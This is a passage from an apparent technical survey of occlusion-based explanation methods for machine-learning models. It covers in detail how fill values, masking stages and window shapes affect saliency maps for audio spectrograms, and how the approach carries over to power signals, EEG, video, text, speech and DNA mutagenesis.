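Suppose the decibel scale runs from −80 for silence to 0 for the loudest point in the clip, and the standardization uses a mean of −40 dB and a standard deviation of 20 dB. The Python audio library librosa produces this decibel scale if the user sets the clip's peak as the reference, because by default it cuts off everything more than 80 dB below the peak.

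| Level | In decibels | After standardization |
|---|---|---|
| Loudest point | 0 | 2 |
| Average | −40 | 0 |
| Silence | −80 | −2 |

Writing 0 into the decibel grid inserts the loudest possible sound, while writing it after standardization inserts an average level, which has 10,000 times the energy of the silence at −80 dB. Captum and Xplique both use 0 by default, so neither inserts silence on this scale. If the window covers a pause between two words, this default adds sound to the pause. To insert silence, the user would have to write −80 before standardization or −2 after it.

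A "mean" fill is also ambiguous, because a mean computed before the logarithm can be much louder than one computed after it. If half the cells are at 0 dB and half at −80 dB, the mean energy is about half that of the loud cells, or −3 dB, while the mean of the decibel values is −40 dB.

In *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) tested how much the fill affects explanations of a network that detects singing. They used SoundLIME, an audio version of LIME, which hides random sets of segments instead of one segment at a time. For eight excerpts, they compared five fills: zero, the lowest value in the dataset, the lowest value in the excerpt, the excerpt's mean, and noise. Changing the fill changed which three segments ranked as most important, usually with little overlap.

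They then built excerpts with a known answer from songs that had separate vocal and instrumental tracks. Each excerpt had ten time segments, three with only vocals and seven with only instruments. The network detected singing in 656 of these excerpts. SoundLIME picked out exactly the three vocal segments in 34% of them with the mean as the fill, 23.9% with zero, 18.4% with noise and 7.2% with the excerpt's lowest value. Random guessing would give 0.8%. The differences were smaller for finding at least two of the three, which SoundLIME did in 84% of the excerpts with the mean, 81% with zero, 80% with noise and 63% with the lowest value.

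The near-silent fill did worst, though it might seem the most natural choice, possibly because the detector responds to a sudden gap in the music. A weakness of the test is that it assumes the network used only the vocal segments. Mishra and colleagues add that the network had trained on singing mixed with instruments, so segments of bare vocals were unlike its training data. The result supports using the mean for this network and for time segments, and shows that a fill needs testing before use.

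### Hiding sound in the waveform, the transform or the features

The user can hide part of a sound at three stages: in the waveform, in the STFT, or in the finished log-mel features.

| Stage | What zero means | Side effects | Can the user listen to the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | Silence at every frequency | Clicks at hard edges; partly silenced columns | Yes |
| STFT | No energy in the chosen cells | Overlapping frames contradict each other | Yes, after rebuilding a waveform |
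| Log-mel features | Depends on the scale | Overlapping frames contradict each other | Not directly |

Silencing part of the waveform creates spectral leakage. The Fourier transform describes a frame as a sum of steady waves, and an abrupt cut requires waves of many frequencies. A pure tone that should fill one or two rows of the spectrogram then smears into a vertical streak. Fading the ends of each frame doesn't prevent this, because the cut usually falls in the middle of a frame. Fading the sound out and back in over a few milliseconds reduces the streak but makes the edges of the hidden region less sharp.

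The gap also looks shorter in the spectrogram than in the recording. With 64-millisecond frames taken every 25 milliseconds, silencing 200 milliseconds leaves only five or six columns completely silent, and about five more contain a mixture of sound and silence. Li and colleagues noticed the streaks and the narrowing, and avoided them by masking the log-mel features instead.

Masking the features keeps the edges clean, but neighbouring frames share most of their samples. In the spectrograms used in *Audio Inpainting in Time-Frequency Domain with Phase-Aware Prior* (2026), a study of restoring missing sound, blanking one column affects 128 milliseconds of audio and blanking six affects 288. Each extra column adds only 32 milliseconds, so every instant falls in about four frames. If the occlusion window hides one of them, the other three still contain the sound.

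For the same reason, a masked spectrogram may not match any real sound. If a click is clearly present in three overlapping frames, it can't be completely absent from the fourth unless it falls where that frame fades to nothing. A real sound also can't fill a perfect rectangle or leave one empty, because anything that starts and stops abruptly spreads over a range of frequencies. If you rebuild a waveform from the masked STFT and compute its spectrogram again, some energy from the surroundings will leak back into the masked area.

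An advantage of masking the STFT is that zero always means no energy, and the later steps convert it to the right value. In *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024) apply masks at this stage and rebuild the sound using the original phase, so people can listen to what the mask keeps. They can't do this directly from mel features, because each mel band merges several frequencies. Their masks come from a trained network instead of a sliding window.

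They tested their method with masks on the STFT and with masks on the mel features, and it scored about the same. Given only the part the mask kept, the classifier chose the original label 42% of the time in both cases. For a simple gradient map, however, removing the highlighted part lowered the classifier's output by 0.05 on average with STFT masks and 0.10 with mel masks. The maps changed along with the masks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the masking stage.

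The order of the steps can also change parts of the grid that the window never touched. Suppose a clip contains a bang at 0 dB and birdsong at −30 dB, measured from the clip's peak. If the user silences the bang in the waveform, the birdsong becomes the loudest sound and rises to 0 dB. The cut-off also moves down, so faint sounds that were below it reappear. PyTorch's audio library also has a cut-off that depends on the peak. The user can prevent these changes by taking the reference and the cut-off from the intact clip and reusing them for every masked copy.

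The effect of noise also depends on the stage at which it is added. Li and colleagues added random noise to either the waveform or the log-mel features, and measured mean average precision, a score for sound labelling on which 1 is perfect. A network that combines convolution with recurrence scored 0.158 with noise in the waveform and 0.049 with noise in the features. A transformer scored 0.191 with noise in the waveform and 0.248 with noise in the features. The more harmful stage can therefore differ between networks, but the two kinds of noise weren't equally strong, so the figures don't show that one stage is worse in general.

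### How classifiers label the fill

*Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) examines what a classifier outputs when the fill replaces part or all of a sound. It tests three classifiers trained on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sound clips with 527 classes. One is AST, a transformer trained with SpecAugment, which hides random parts of the training spectrograms. The other two are versions of PANNs, a convolutional network, and differ only in whether they were trained with SpecAugment.

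The researchers took 1,100 clips, 50 from each of 22 classes, including dogs, rain, speech and bagpipes. They applied three fills to the STFT: zero, the average magnitude of each frequency over the clip, and noise scaled to that average. They first replaced the whole sound. The table gives the class with the highest average probability in each case.

| Fill | AST, trained with masks | PANNs, trained without masks | PANNs, trained with masks |
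|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Silence (0.61) | Silence (0.33) | Music (0.19) |
| Mean | Mains hum (0.69) | Buzzer (0.22) | Sine wave (0.51) |
| Noise | White noise (0.47) | White noise (0.34) | Static (0.23) |

These labels mostly make sense. "Silence" is correct for an empty recording, and the mean fill holds each frequency at a constant level, which produces something like a hum. The mean fill keeps the clip's average spectrum, so its label depends on the original sound. For example, AST mostly labelled mean-filled clips of frying food "mains hum" and mean-filled clips of owls "sine wave".

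García-Peguinho and colleagues conclude that none of the fills is neutral. They count a fill as neutral if the classifier gives every class a probability of 0.5. This standard is questionable, because a classifier that knows nothing about a clip should give rare classes low probabilities. "Music" is one of AudioSet's most common labels, so a probability of 0.19 for an empty clip may partly reflect how common the label is. Still, a user explaining the class "white noise" or "silence" shouldn't use a fill that is itself evidence for that class.

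The researchers then hid only parts of each clip. They divided the spectrogram into 25 rectangular blocks and kept a random selection, about half on average. They redrew the block boundaries 300 times and made 32 masks each time, or 9,600 masks per clip. For each masked copy, they treated the logits of all 527 classes as one point, v_partial, and compared it with the points for the original and the fully filled clip:

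d = v_original − v_filled

τ = (v_partial − v_filled) · d / |d|²

off-axis distance = |v_partial − v_filled − τd|

Here d is the line from the filled clip's output to the original's, and τ is how far along this line the masked copy's output lies, from 0 for the filled clip to 1 for the original. For AST, the off-axis distance averaged 41% to 53% of the total distance from the filled clip's output, and for PANNs it averaged 67% to 77%. It would be zero if revealing more of the clip only moved the output straight towards the original's.

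These percentages don't add up to 100% because the two distances are the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, and the total distance is the hypotenuse. If the off-axis distance is 77% of the total, the distance along the line is still about 64%.

Off-axis movement can also occur when the fill is perfect. Suppose a clip contains a dog and rain, with logits of 4 and 4, and filling the whole clip gives logits of 0 and 0. A perfect fill over the dog alone would give 0 and 4. That output is 71% off-axis, although the classifier has responded as it should. When a clip contains several sounds, hiding different parts should affect different classes, and the line can't represent that.

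Much of the off-axis movement was similar from clip to clip, which is better evidence that the fill has an effect. For PANNs without mask training and with zero fill, the movement was concentrated in about 8 of a possible 526 dimensions. One direction accounted for 32% of the variance, and it stayed nearly the same however much of the clip the mask kept. Different sounds should usually move the output in different directions, so a shared direction suggests a common cause. The shared direction might still partly reflect classes that often occur together.

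### The effect of training with masks

Training with SpecAugment made PANNs more stable when the fill was zero. The off-axis distance varied about half as much within each clip (an average standard deviation of 7.5 instead of 14.6), and it was much smaller when the mask hid most of the clip. The training made little difference for the mean and noise fills. However, the main off-axis direction became less consistent across amounts of masking, with its average similarity falling from 0.95 to 0.71, which would make the remaining effect harder to correct.

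García-Peguinho and colleagues attribute the improvement to training with zero-filled masks. However, the original version of that training, *SpecAugment* (2019), standardizes the features to a mean of zero, so its masks contain the average level, whereas zero in the STFT means silence. If PANNs was trained in the original way, it learned to tolerate masked regions in general, not regions filled with silence specifically.

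The shape and size of the masks used in training probably matter too. SpecAugment hides either a block of time at every frequency or a band of frequencies at every time. *From Masking to Merging* (2026) gives AST's maximum mask sizes as 192 frames and 48 mel bands. *Full-Frequency Temporal Patching and Structured Masking for Enhanced Audio Classification* (2025) describes a training method that uses full-height strips for 70% of the masked area and fills them with the spectrogram's mean. Models trained in these ways get many inputs with missing strips but few or none with small missing squares, so hiding a strip produces an input closer to their training data.

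### What carries over to a single window

An occlusion map hides one window at a time, a case García-Peguinho and colleagues almost never tested. If each of 25 blocks has an even chance of staying, fewer than one mask in a million hides exactly one block. The off-axis distance tended to shrink for AST as the mask kept more of the clip, and for PANNs it peaked when about half the clip was hidden. A small window should therefore produce a smaller off-axis distance than random masks do, but the drop it is meant to measure is also smaller.

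One finding does apply to small windows. When noise replaced less than a quarter of a clip, AST's logit for the labelled class was, on average, even further from its value for an all-noise clip than it was for the intact clip. Hiding a sound with a small window of noise might therefore raise the score of the correct class, and the map would then mark that sound as evidence against the class.

These classifiers have sigmoid outputs, so their classes don't compete for probability. In a softmax sound classifier they do, so anyone explaining one should also record the outputs for classes that describe the fill, such as "silence" and "static", to check whether they gain probability when part of the input is hidden.

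### Many short gaps and one long gap

Li and colleagues hid five seconds of each ten-second AudioSet clip and measured the mean average precision of four networks. They either hid one continuous stretch or alternated equal lengths of sound and silence.

| What the network receives | Transformer | Convolution and transformer | ResNet-50 | Convolution and recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole clip | 0.411 | 0.411 | 0.382 | 0.406 |
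| Middle five seconds hidden | 0.337 | 0.331 | 0.299 | 0.339 |
| Alternate seconds hidden | 0.321 | 0.292 | 0.237 | 0.308 |
| Alternate half-seconds hidden | 0.236 | 0.140 | 0.130 | 0.213 |
| Alternate quarter-seconds hidden | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.067 |
| Alternate eighths of a second hidden | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| The remaining eighths joined together | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.266 | 0.296 |

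One long gap lowered the networks' scores by about a fifth, while forty gaps of an eighth of a second lowered them by more than nine tenths. Li and colleagues compare this threshold to the limits of human memory, but the last row suggests a simpler explanation. When they cut out the silences and joined the remaining fragments, the scores recovered almost to the level of the long gap. The fragments contained enough information, but the regular silences between them had disrupted the networks. The joined audio still had dozens of abrupt cuts, so the cuts alone can't have been the main problem.

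This is one of the clearest cases of missingness bias. It is mostly not a concern for ordinary occlusion, because a single window makes only one gap. It is a concern for methods that hide many small regions at once, because hiding the same total amount of sound can have a small or an enormous effect, depending on how it is divided.

Li and colleagues also silenced the moments where annotators had marked the labelled sounds. The networks still scored between 0.18 and 0.20, about half their normal score. They must have been using other sounds in the clip, or perhaps the timing of the gaps, which matches that of the missing sounds. An occlusion map of a bark may therefore be faint because the network can already predict a dog from the sounds of a park in the background.

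### Squares, strips and bands

Time and frequency have different units, so a square window is square only in grid cells. On the grid of 64 rows and 400 columns, an 8 × 8 window covers 200 milliseconds and a range of frequencies that depends on its vertical position. The window's shape should depend on what the user wants to know. Hiding a strip that covers every frequency shows which times the model relied on, a band that runs the length of the clip shows which frequencies, and a smaller rectangle tests a particular combination of time and frequency.

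The choice also affects the number of runs. Without overlap, that grid has 400 positions for an 8 × 8 window, 50 for a strip eight columns wide and 8 for a band eight rows high. Scanning with strips and then bands takes 58 runs, and the user can then limit tests with small rectangles to the areas where both scans show an effect. This could miss evidence that a large window doesn't isolate, such as a duplicated sound.

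Tilkorn, Mittag and Möller (2021), in *Visualising and Explaining Deep Learning Models for Speech Quality Prediction*, used all three shapes on a network that predicts how listeners would rate a phone call from 1 to 5. On spectrograms 48 pixels high and 1,300 wide, they used 24-pixel squares for local faults, strips 13 pixels wide for interruptions, and bands 2, 4, 6 or 8 pixels high for faults at particular frequencies. The stride always matched the window, so the three shapes together need about 260 runs per recording.

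The maps were hard to interpret because hiding part of a call adds a fault of its own. Masking usually lowered the predicted rating of good recordings and raised that of bad ones. Hiding noise sometimes improved the rating, but hiding a severe, clearly visible disturbance didn't always do so. Tilkorn and colleagues think the silence they inserted could be worse than the disturbance it replaced, so a zero or negative effect in such a map doesn't show that the model ignored the fault. Masking empty regions had no effect, but that is a weak check if the fill is silence, since it replaces silence with silence.

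For a speaker-recognition network, the model's structure can help in choosing the width of the hidden strip. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Phonemes Contribute to Deep Speaker Models?*, used a strip of seven frames because each unit in the last convolutional layer of one of their networks takes input from seven frames. They moved the strip one frame at a time, filled it with a blur and recorded the fall in the speaker's logit. On average across speakers, vowels mattered most, and sounds such as "f" and "s" were among the least important.

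For the two networks with this seven-frame range, the occlusion maps agreed closely with maps from LayerCAM, a gradient-based method, with average correlations of about 0.87. For two other convolutional networks, the correlations were only 0.14 and 0.32. The occlusion window didn't match these two networks, but the researchers attribute the low correlations to LayerCAM. The occlusion results give some support to this explanation, because they ranked the speech sounds similarly for both kinds of network, with correlations above 0.92. But using the same blur and window for every network could also have made the rankings more alike.

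*What Did the MLLM Hear?* (Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues, 2026) presents STAG, which uses full-width bands to explain the captions that language models write for sounds. It divides the frequency range into ten mel-spaced bands, removes one band at a time from the STFT of the whole recording, rebuilds the waveform and measures how much the probability of each word in the caption falls. Ten extra runs are enough to score every word. At 16,000 samples per second, equal mel spacing would make the lowest band about 200 Hz wide and the highest nearly 2,000 Hz wide.

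STAG gets timing from the model's internal activations. It multiplies each band's score by each moment's score to make a map, which saves many runs but can mark the wrong cells. For example, if an alarm starts with a high tone and ends with a low one, both tones and both moments matter, so the product marks four combinations, including a low tone at the start and a high tone at the end that never occurred. Cascone and colleagues acknowledge this limit. STAG also sets negative scores to zero, so it can't show sounds that counted against a word.

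The researchers tested the maps by deleting the marked regions for 1,025 sounds mentioned in captions. The deletions covered 26% of the time–frequency grid on average and removed 37% of the energy. The average fall in log-probability was 0.925 for words describing the target sound and 0.562 for words describing other sounds, equivalent to multiplying their probabilities by about 0.40 and 0.57. In 59.5% of cases, the model no longer mentioned the target sound when it wrote a new caption. The regions clearly mattered more for the target, but deleting them also made words for other sounds much less likely. The test data had no frequency labels, so the researchers could judge the frequency axis of their maps only by eye.

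Some methods use patches that aren't rectangular. *SPES* (2024), which explains speech-to-text models, groups neighbouring cells of similar energy into patches that follow patterns such as formants, the resonances that distinguish vowels. This keeps each pattern whole, but hiding it leaves a hole with the pattern's outline, just as cutting a dog out of a photograph leaves a dog-shaped hole.

### Why hiding one harmonic may show nothing

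A musical note or a sung vowel consists of a fundamental frequency and harmonics at whole multiples of it. A note at 220 Hz also has energy at 440, 660, 880, 1,100 and 1,320 Hz, and usually at higher multiples. On the 64-band grid, these six frequencies lie near rows 7, 13, 17, 21, 24 and 27.

If a window hides the harmonic at 660 Hz, the others still reveal the pitch, because the harmonics are 220 Hz apart. People hear the same pitch even when the fundamental is missing. If a classifier can recognise the note from any few harmonics, the harmonics are redundant, like the two dogs in the earlier example, and hiding them one at a time gives a blank map.

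A taller window hides more harmonics but also everything between them. A better test hides all the harmonics at once with a comb-shaped window of narrow bands at 220, 440, 660 Hz and so on. A second comb, with bands of the same width halfway between the harmonics, serves as a control. If the first comb causes a large drop and the second doesn't, the model was probably using the note. This stops working above about 5,000 Hz on the 64-band grid, because the grid's bands there are more than 220 Hz apart and can't separate the harmonics.

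The comb has to change shape with the pitch on a mel scale, but not on a constant-Q spectrogram, where every octave has the same number of rows. With 12 rows per octave, the second to sixth harmonics of any note are about 12, 19, 24, 28 and 31 rows above the fundamental.

A blank map could also mean that the model doesn't use harmonics. *Music Classification* (2021), a tutorial, notes that ordinary convolutional networks hardly account for harmonic relationships, since their small filters cover neighbouring rows. Networks designed for harmonics nevertheless performed only about as well as ordinary ones. Hiding one harmonic at a time can't distinguish a model that can use any of several harmonics from one that uses none, but the comb can.

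### Setting the window in milliseconds and hertz

A window size in pixels means little without the frame length, the distance between frames and the frequency scale. If frames last F milliseconds and start every H milliseconds, a window k columns wide touches

(k − 1) · H + F

milliseconds of sound. With the 64-millisecond frames and 25-millisecond steps used above, eight columns touch 239 milliseconds. To hide every trace of a 200-millisecond bark, the window must cover all the frames that overlap with it, which can be 11 columns. Those 11 columns touch 314 milliseconds of sound, so the window also removes part of whatever came just before and after the bark.

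For the height of the window, the user can convert the lowest and highest mel values it covers back to hertz:

f = 700 · (10^(m/2595) − 1)

On a mel spectrogram, a window with a fixed number of rows covers the same range in mels wherever it is placed, which suits sounds that people tell apart by ear. To cover a fixed range in hertz, the window needs more rows near the bottom and fewer near the top. Very small windows are of little use in time or frequency, because a window shorter than a frame leaves the sound it covers visible in neighbouring columns, and a 25-millisecond frame can't separate frequencies much closer than 40 Hz.

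The conversion is simpler when the frequency scale is linear and the frames don't overlap. In *A XAI-Based Framework for Frequency Subband Characterization of Cough Spectrograms*, Amado-Caballero, San-José-Revuelta and colleagues (2025) cut recordings of 17 patients into non-overlapping 10-millisecond frames. Each cell covers 10 milliseconds and about 100 Hz, so a 5 × 5 window would cover 50 milliseconds and about 500 Hz anywhere in the grid.

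The researchers averaged the occlusion maps of each patient's coughs to select parts of the spectrogram, which they then divided into five frequency bands. The average is easier to interpret on the frequency axis than on the time axis, because coughs that start at different moments blur together. An earlier version of their analysis had been very sensitive to when each cough began and ended. Their network only separated coughs from other sounds, so its maps show which parts of the spectrogram identify a sound as a cough. The differences between diseases come from the later analysis of the frequency bands.

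When recordings differ in length, a window that spans a fixed fraction of the spectrogram, such as a tenth, covers half a second of a five-second clip but three seconds of a thirty-second one, so the maps aren't comparable. *SPES* avoids this by increasing the number of patches in proportion to the length of the recording, which keeps their size roughly constant. It also caps the number of patches to limit computing time, so beyond a certain length the patches start to grow again.

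## How does the method carry over to signals, video, text and DNA?

Occlusion works on any input that the user can alter, as long as the model accepts the altered version. For each new kind of input, the user has to decide how much to hide at once and what to put in its place. The replacement can break a pattern found in all real inputs, such as the rhythm of a voltage signal or the grammar of a sentence, and the model's output may change for that reason alone.

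### A flat line in a signal that should swing

Chen and colleagues explain a network that sorts recordings of mains voltage into 15 kinds of disturbance. Each recording has 640 samples and covers ten cycles of the 50 Hz voltage, so their 64-sample window hides exactly one cycle. Wherever the window starts, it hides one peak and one trough, which a shorter window might not. It moves 8 samples at a time, giving 73 positions.

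One occlusion method for mains-voltage signals fills the window with zeros. But a stretch of zeros in a mains voltage is an interruption, which is one of the classifier's 15 classes. Filling part of a healthy cycle therefore adds a disturbance, while filling a real interruption changes almost nothing.

The recordings are synthetic, so the researchers know where each disturbance lies and can measure how much of the map's total score falls inside it. The table also gives results for the 5th-percentile map, which combines the maps of many slightly different networks.

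| Disturbance | What the voltage does | Share of score inside, ordinary map | Share inside, 5th-percentile map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory transient | Rings briefly | 0.617 | 0.729 |
| Swell | Rises for a while | 0.437 | 0.627 |
| Sag | Drops for a while | 0.363 | 0.323 |
| Interruption | Falls to almost nothing | 0.125 | 0.078 |
| Notch | Dips very briefly, again and again | 0.034 | 0.038 |
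| Spike | Peaks very briefly, again and again | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Impulsive transient | Jumps once, very briefly | 0.010 | 0.008 |

A map with the same score everywhere would exceed 0.125 for any interruption longer than one and a quarter cycles. Chen and colleagues suggest the zero fill as a plausible cause. The low figures for notches, spikes and impulses are due more to the window. If a single sample decided the output, a correct map would still put only 1/64 (1.6%) of its total score on that sample.

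The seven classes in the table average 0.23, while all 15 classes average 0.641. The overall average is higher because the other eight classes contain a disturbance that lasts for the whole recording, so any map scores about 1 on them.

A healthy cycle would probably be a better fill than zeros. The user could copy one from an undisturbed part of the recording or calculate the ideal wave. Because the window is exactly one cycle long, the copy would join an undisturbed wave without a jump. This fill would remove a sag but leave a normal cycle unchanged.

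### Maps from a hundred possible networks

Training could have ended with slightly different weights that fit the data about as well, and the network might then have used other parts of the signal. Chen and colleagues estimate how much this matters with a Laplace approximation, which treats the weights as draws from a bell curve centred on the trained values. The curve is wider in directions where changing the weights has less effect on the fit to the training data.

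They draw 100 sets of weights, compute an occlusion map for each, and take percentiles of the scores at every moment. A high value in the 5th-percentile map means that nearly all the sampled networks relied on that moment. Three sampled networks correctly classified one recording that contained both flicker and a sag, but their maps differed on whether the flicker, the sag or both had mattered.

Varying every weight takes 27.7 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.125 seconds for ordinary occlusion. Varying only the last layer takes about 0.11 seconds, because the program can run the rest of the network once for each hidden position and reuse the results.

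The 5th-percentile map had a larger share of its score inside swells and oscillatory transients than the ordinary map, but its highest-scoring moments overlapped less with those disturbances. For swells, the overlap fell from 0.748 to 0.603, where 1 is a perfect match. The map also reflected the network in use less accurately. When the researchers deleted blocks of the signal in order of importance, the class probability averaged 0.327 with this map and 0.309 with the ordinary one, where lower is better. This is to be expected because the map summarises 100 networks, none of which is the one in use.

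### What absolute values lose

*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* explains a network that separates 70 people with depression from 70 without, using brain waves from 19 electrodes. The paper divides the recordings into two-second segments of 400 samples. The window hides 50 samples, a quarter of a second, on one channel at a time and moves in steps of 25 samples, which gives 15 positions per channel and 285 runs of the network per segment.

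The quarter-second window holds two and a half cycles of a 10 Hz rhythm but only half a cycle of a 2 Hz one, so it suits fast brain waves better than slow ones. The hidden stretch is filled with zero, which is the channel's average level after standardization. A flat line on one channel while the other 18 continue looks more like a faulty electrode than a quiet brain. The researchers had also subtracted the average of all 19 channels at each instant, so the voltages summed to zero before standardization, and flattening one channel breaks that relationship.

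The researchers take the absolute value of each change in probability and combine the results over time into one score per channel. Suppose hiding either of two parts of one channel lowers the probability by 0.2, while on another channel hiding one part lowers it by 0.2 and hiding the other raises it by 0.2. Both channels average 0.2, although the second contains as much evidence against the class as for it. Averaging the signed values would give 0.2 and 0, which wrongly suggests that the second channel has no effect. *Context-aware sequence-to-function model of human gene regulation* describes the same dilemma for gradient scores on DNA. Summing positive and negative scores separately avoids both problems.

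Chen and colleagues also use absolute values, then rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, so the maps no longer show how large the drops were. The absolute values probably hide fewer increases in their maps, because the network was nearly certain of most answers and a probability near 1 can hardly rise. But the researchers found an average rank correlation of only 0.22 between the maps and the drops from single windows. Only averaging and taking absolute values could have changed the order. Many drops may have been so small that averaging was enough to reorder them.

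In the EEG study, the scores over time were unstable across people and training runs, so the researchers focused on which channels and frequency bands mattered. They used occlusion only to score channels, which would take 19 runs per segment instead of 285 if they hid a whole channel at a time. The study also tested replacing a channel with the same channel from other segments. This gives the network a real brain wave, but one that doesn't match the other 18 channels.

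### Following a moving object

A video adds time to the two dimensions of a picture, so the obvious window is a box that covers the same square in several frames. If a diver falls through the picture, such a box hides the diver in one frame and empty air in the next. In *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues move the window with the motion instead:

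1. Place a grid of points over the first frame, 8 pixels apart, with a 16-pixel square around each.
2. Estimate the optical flow, which is how far each part of the picture moves between frames, and shift every point and its square accordingly. Stop following a point if it leaves the picture.
3. Compare the paths of the points, and merge each window with the three whose motion is most similar.
4. Hide each merged window through the whole clip and record the class score.

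Merging lets one window hide more of a person who covers several squares. The similarity formula uses only motion, though, so it can also merge two runners on opposite sides of the picture. This would help if the classifier needed only one of the runners, but the map couldn't then show which of them mattered.

Uchiyama and colleagues tested the method on UCF101, a collection of short clips of people doing things such as diving. They scored each map by its insertion score minus its deletion score, so a higher result is better.

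| Method | Score, first network (R3D) | Score, second network (R(2+1)D) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 0.424 | 0.419 |
| Window that follows the motion | 0.482 | 0.488 |
| The same, with similar windows merged | 0.489 | 0.507 |

Most of the improvement came before merging. The moving windows lasted for the whole clip and the fixed box for only half of it, so the longer duration may explain part of the gain. Testing a fixed box that lasted the whole clip would have separated the effect of movement from that of duration. The peak of the map also landed on or near the person in 68% of cases, up from 52%, for the first network and in 75%, up from 60%, for the second. That is an improvement only if the networks recognise the action from the person and not from the background, such as a swimming pool.

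Hiding an object for the whole clip gives each window one score for all its frames. The map therefore shows where the object was in each frame, but not whether the take-off or the splash mattered more. The hidden region also moves as the object did, so a network that relies on movement may still classify a black square falling like a diver as diving.

The published formula for the final map also has a weakness. It gives each pixel the sum of the scores from every run in which that pixel stayed visible, so a pixel that no window ever hides, such as background that a moving object uncovers, gets the highest possible score.

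### Deleting a word, marking it or replacing it

In text, the natural unit to hide is usually a word. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) compares three ways to hide one. The table applies each to the paper's example, "It's a masterpiece."

| Method | Result | Grammar | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the word | "It's a." | Broken | Every later word moves up one place |
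| Put a marker for an unknown word in its place | "It's a (unknown)." | A gap where the noun should be | The model may never have met the marker |
| Replace it with likely words | "It's a classic." or "It's a failure." | Usually intact | The new word brings its own evidence |

Suppose a model that judges film reviews treats broken sentences as negative. Deleting almost any word from a positive review then lowers the score, so every word looks important. Deleting a word from a negative review changes nothing, so no word looks important. The maps reflect the model's response to grammar rather than to praise or blame.

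Harbecke and Alt avoid this by using a language model, BERT, to generate 100 likely replacements and averaging the classifier's output over them. This is the conditional sampling described earlier for images. In "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which the classifier RoBERTa correctly classified as negative, "forced" scored high only with this method. BERT's replacements included "warm", "nice" and "beautiful", and each of these changed the classifier's output to "positive", even though "condescending" was still there.

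The high score therefore shows that some other words in place of "forced" would have changed the answer. It doesn't show that the classifier needed "forced". Deleting the word had little effect, so the rest of the sentence was negative enough without it. Defining importance by replacement is sensible, but it differs from defining it by deletion.

The maps from replacement correlated only moderately with those from deletion, at 0.52 on film reviews and 0.60 on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On deciding whether a sentence is grammatical, the correlation was 0.25. This is probably because replacement keeps a correct sentence correct, so no word in it scores highly, while deletion often makes it ungrammatical. Replacement is therefore a poor choice when the model's task is to judge grammar. The correlations for the unknown-word marker were slightly lower still. RoBERTa builds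 rare words from smaller pieces and doesn't need such a marker, so the marker would almost never have appeared in its training.

Harbecke and Alt also calculate the standard deviation of the output over the 100 replacements. This measures how much the choice of word at that position could matter, whatever word is there. A word can score near zero while the standard deviation is high, if some replacements raise the output and others lower it.

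*Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) notes that a language model that predicts pieces of words may not produce a whole word when filling a single gap. Hiding one word in a long text seldom changes the classifier's output much, so it may be better to hide a phrase or sentence.

### Hiding spoken words

In a recording of speech, a word is a stretch of time. Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, use a speech recogniser to find where each word starts and ends, then set the samples in between to zero. They explain a model that turns commands into an action, an object and a place. For "Turn up the bedroom heat", these are the drops in probability:

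| Output | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| Place: bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

Silencing the right word causes the largest drop in each row. But "the" scores slightly higher than "turn" for the action, although it doesn't indicate an increase. Spoken words run into one another, so silencing "the" may cut off the end of "up", or the sudden gap itself may change the model's output.

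On the full set of commands, silencing the highest-scoring words lowered the probability of the action by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.29 for randomly ranked words. On a second task, recognising the speaker's emotion, the figures were 0.51 and 0.27. Emotion also depends on how people speak, which isn't confined to one part of a recording, so Pastor and colleagues also alter the whole recording by changing its pitch or speed or adding noise or echo. For the commands, adding noise had by far the largest effect and changing the pitch had almost none. These scores depend on how strong each change is, so they don't measure how much the model uses pitch in general.

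### DNA, one base at a time

DNA is a string of four bases, A, C, G and T. Researchers train networks to read such strings and predict, for example, how active a gene will be. In-silico mutagenesis, meaning mutation on a computer, explains these predictions by changing one base, running the model again and recording how the prediction changes. It repeats this for each of the three alternatives at every position, so a sequence of L bases takes 3L + 1 runs, including one on the original sequence. *Deep learning for computational biology* calls the resulting grid of four rows and L columns a mutation map.

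For DNA, the method replaces one base at a time, which is occlusion with a window of one base. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, group it with Zeiler and Fergus's experiment. A great advantage is that every replacement is a real base, and genomes differ from one another at many single bases. Each score also shows what the model predicts for that mutation, which biologists want to know anyway. Deleting the base would be riskier because cells read the protein-coding part of a gene in groups of three bases, and a deletion shifts every group after it.

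Researchers often reduce the three scores at a position to one. *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic* averages them and keeps the sign, which separates bases that raise a gene's activity from those that lower it. The average doesn't show whether one mutation or all three are harmful, since drops of 0.6, 0 and 0 have the same mean as three drops of 0.2.

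The number of runs grows quickly. *Predicting dynamic expression patterns in budding yeast* scans 500 bases around the start of each of 3,459 genes, which takes about 5.2 million runs for each model. AlphaGenome, introduced in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026), reads a million bases at once, so a complete scan of one input would need three million runs. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* uses AlphaGenome to scan only the 170 bases around each variant, the same length as the DNA fragments in its laboratory tests. This takes 510 mutants for each variant.

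### When one base is too small

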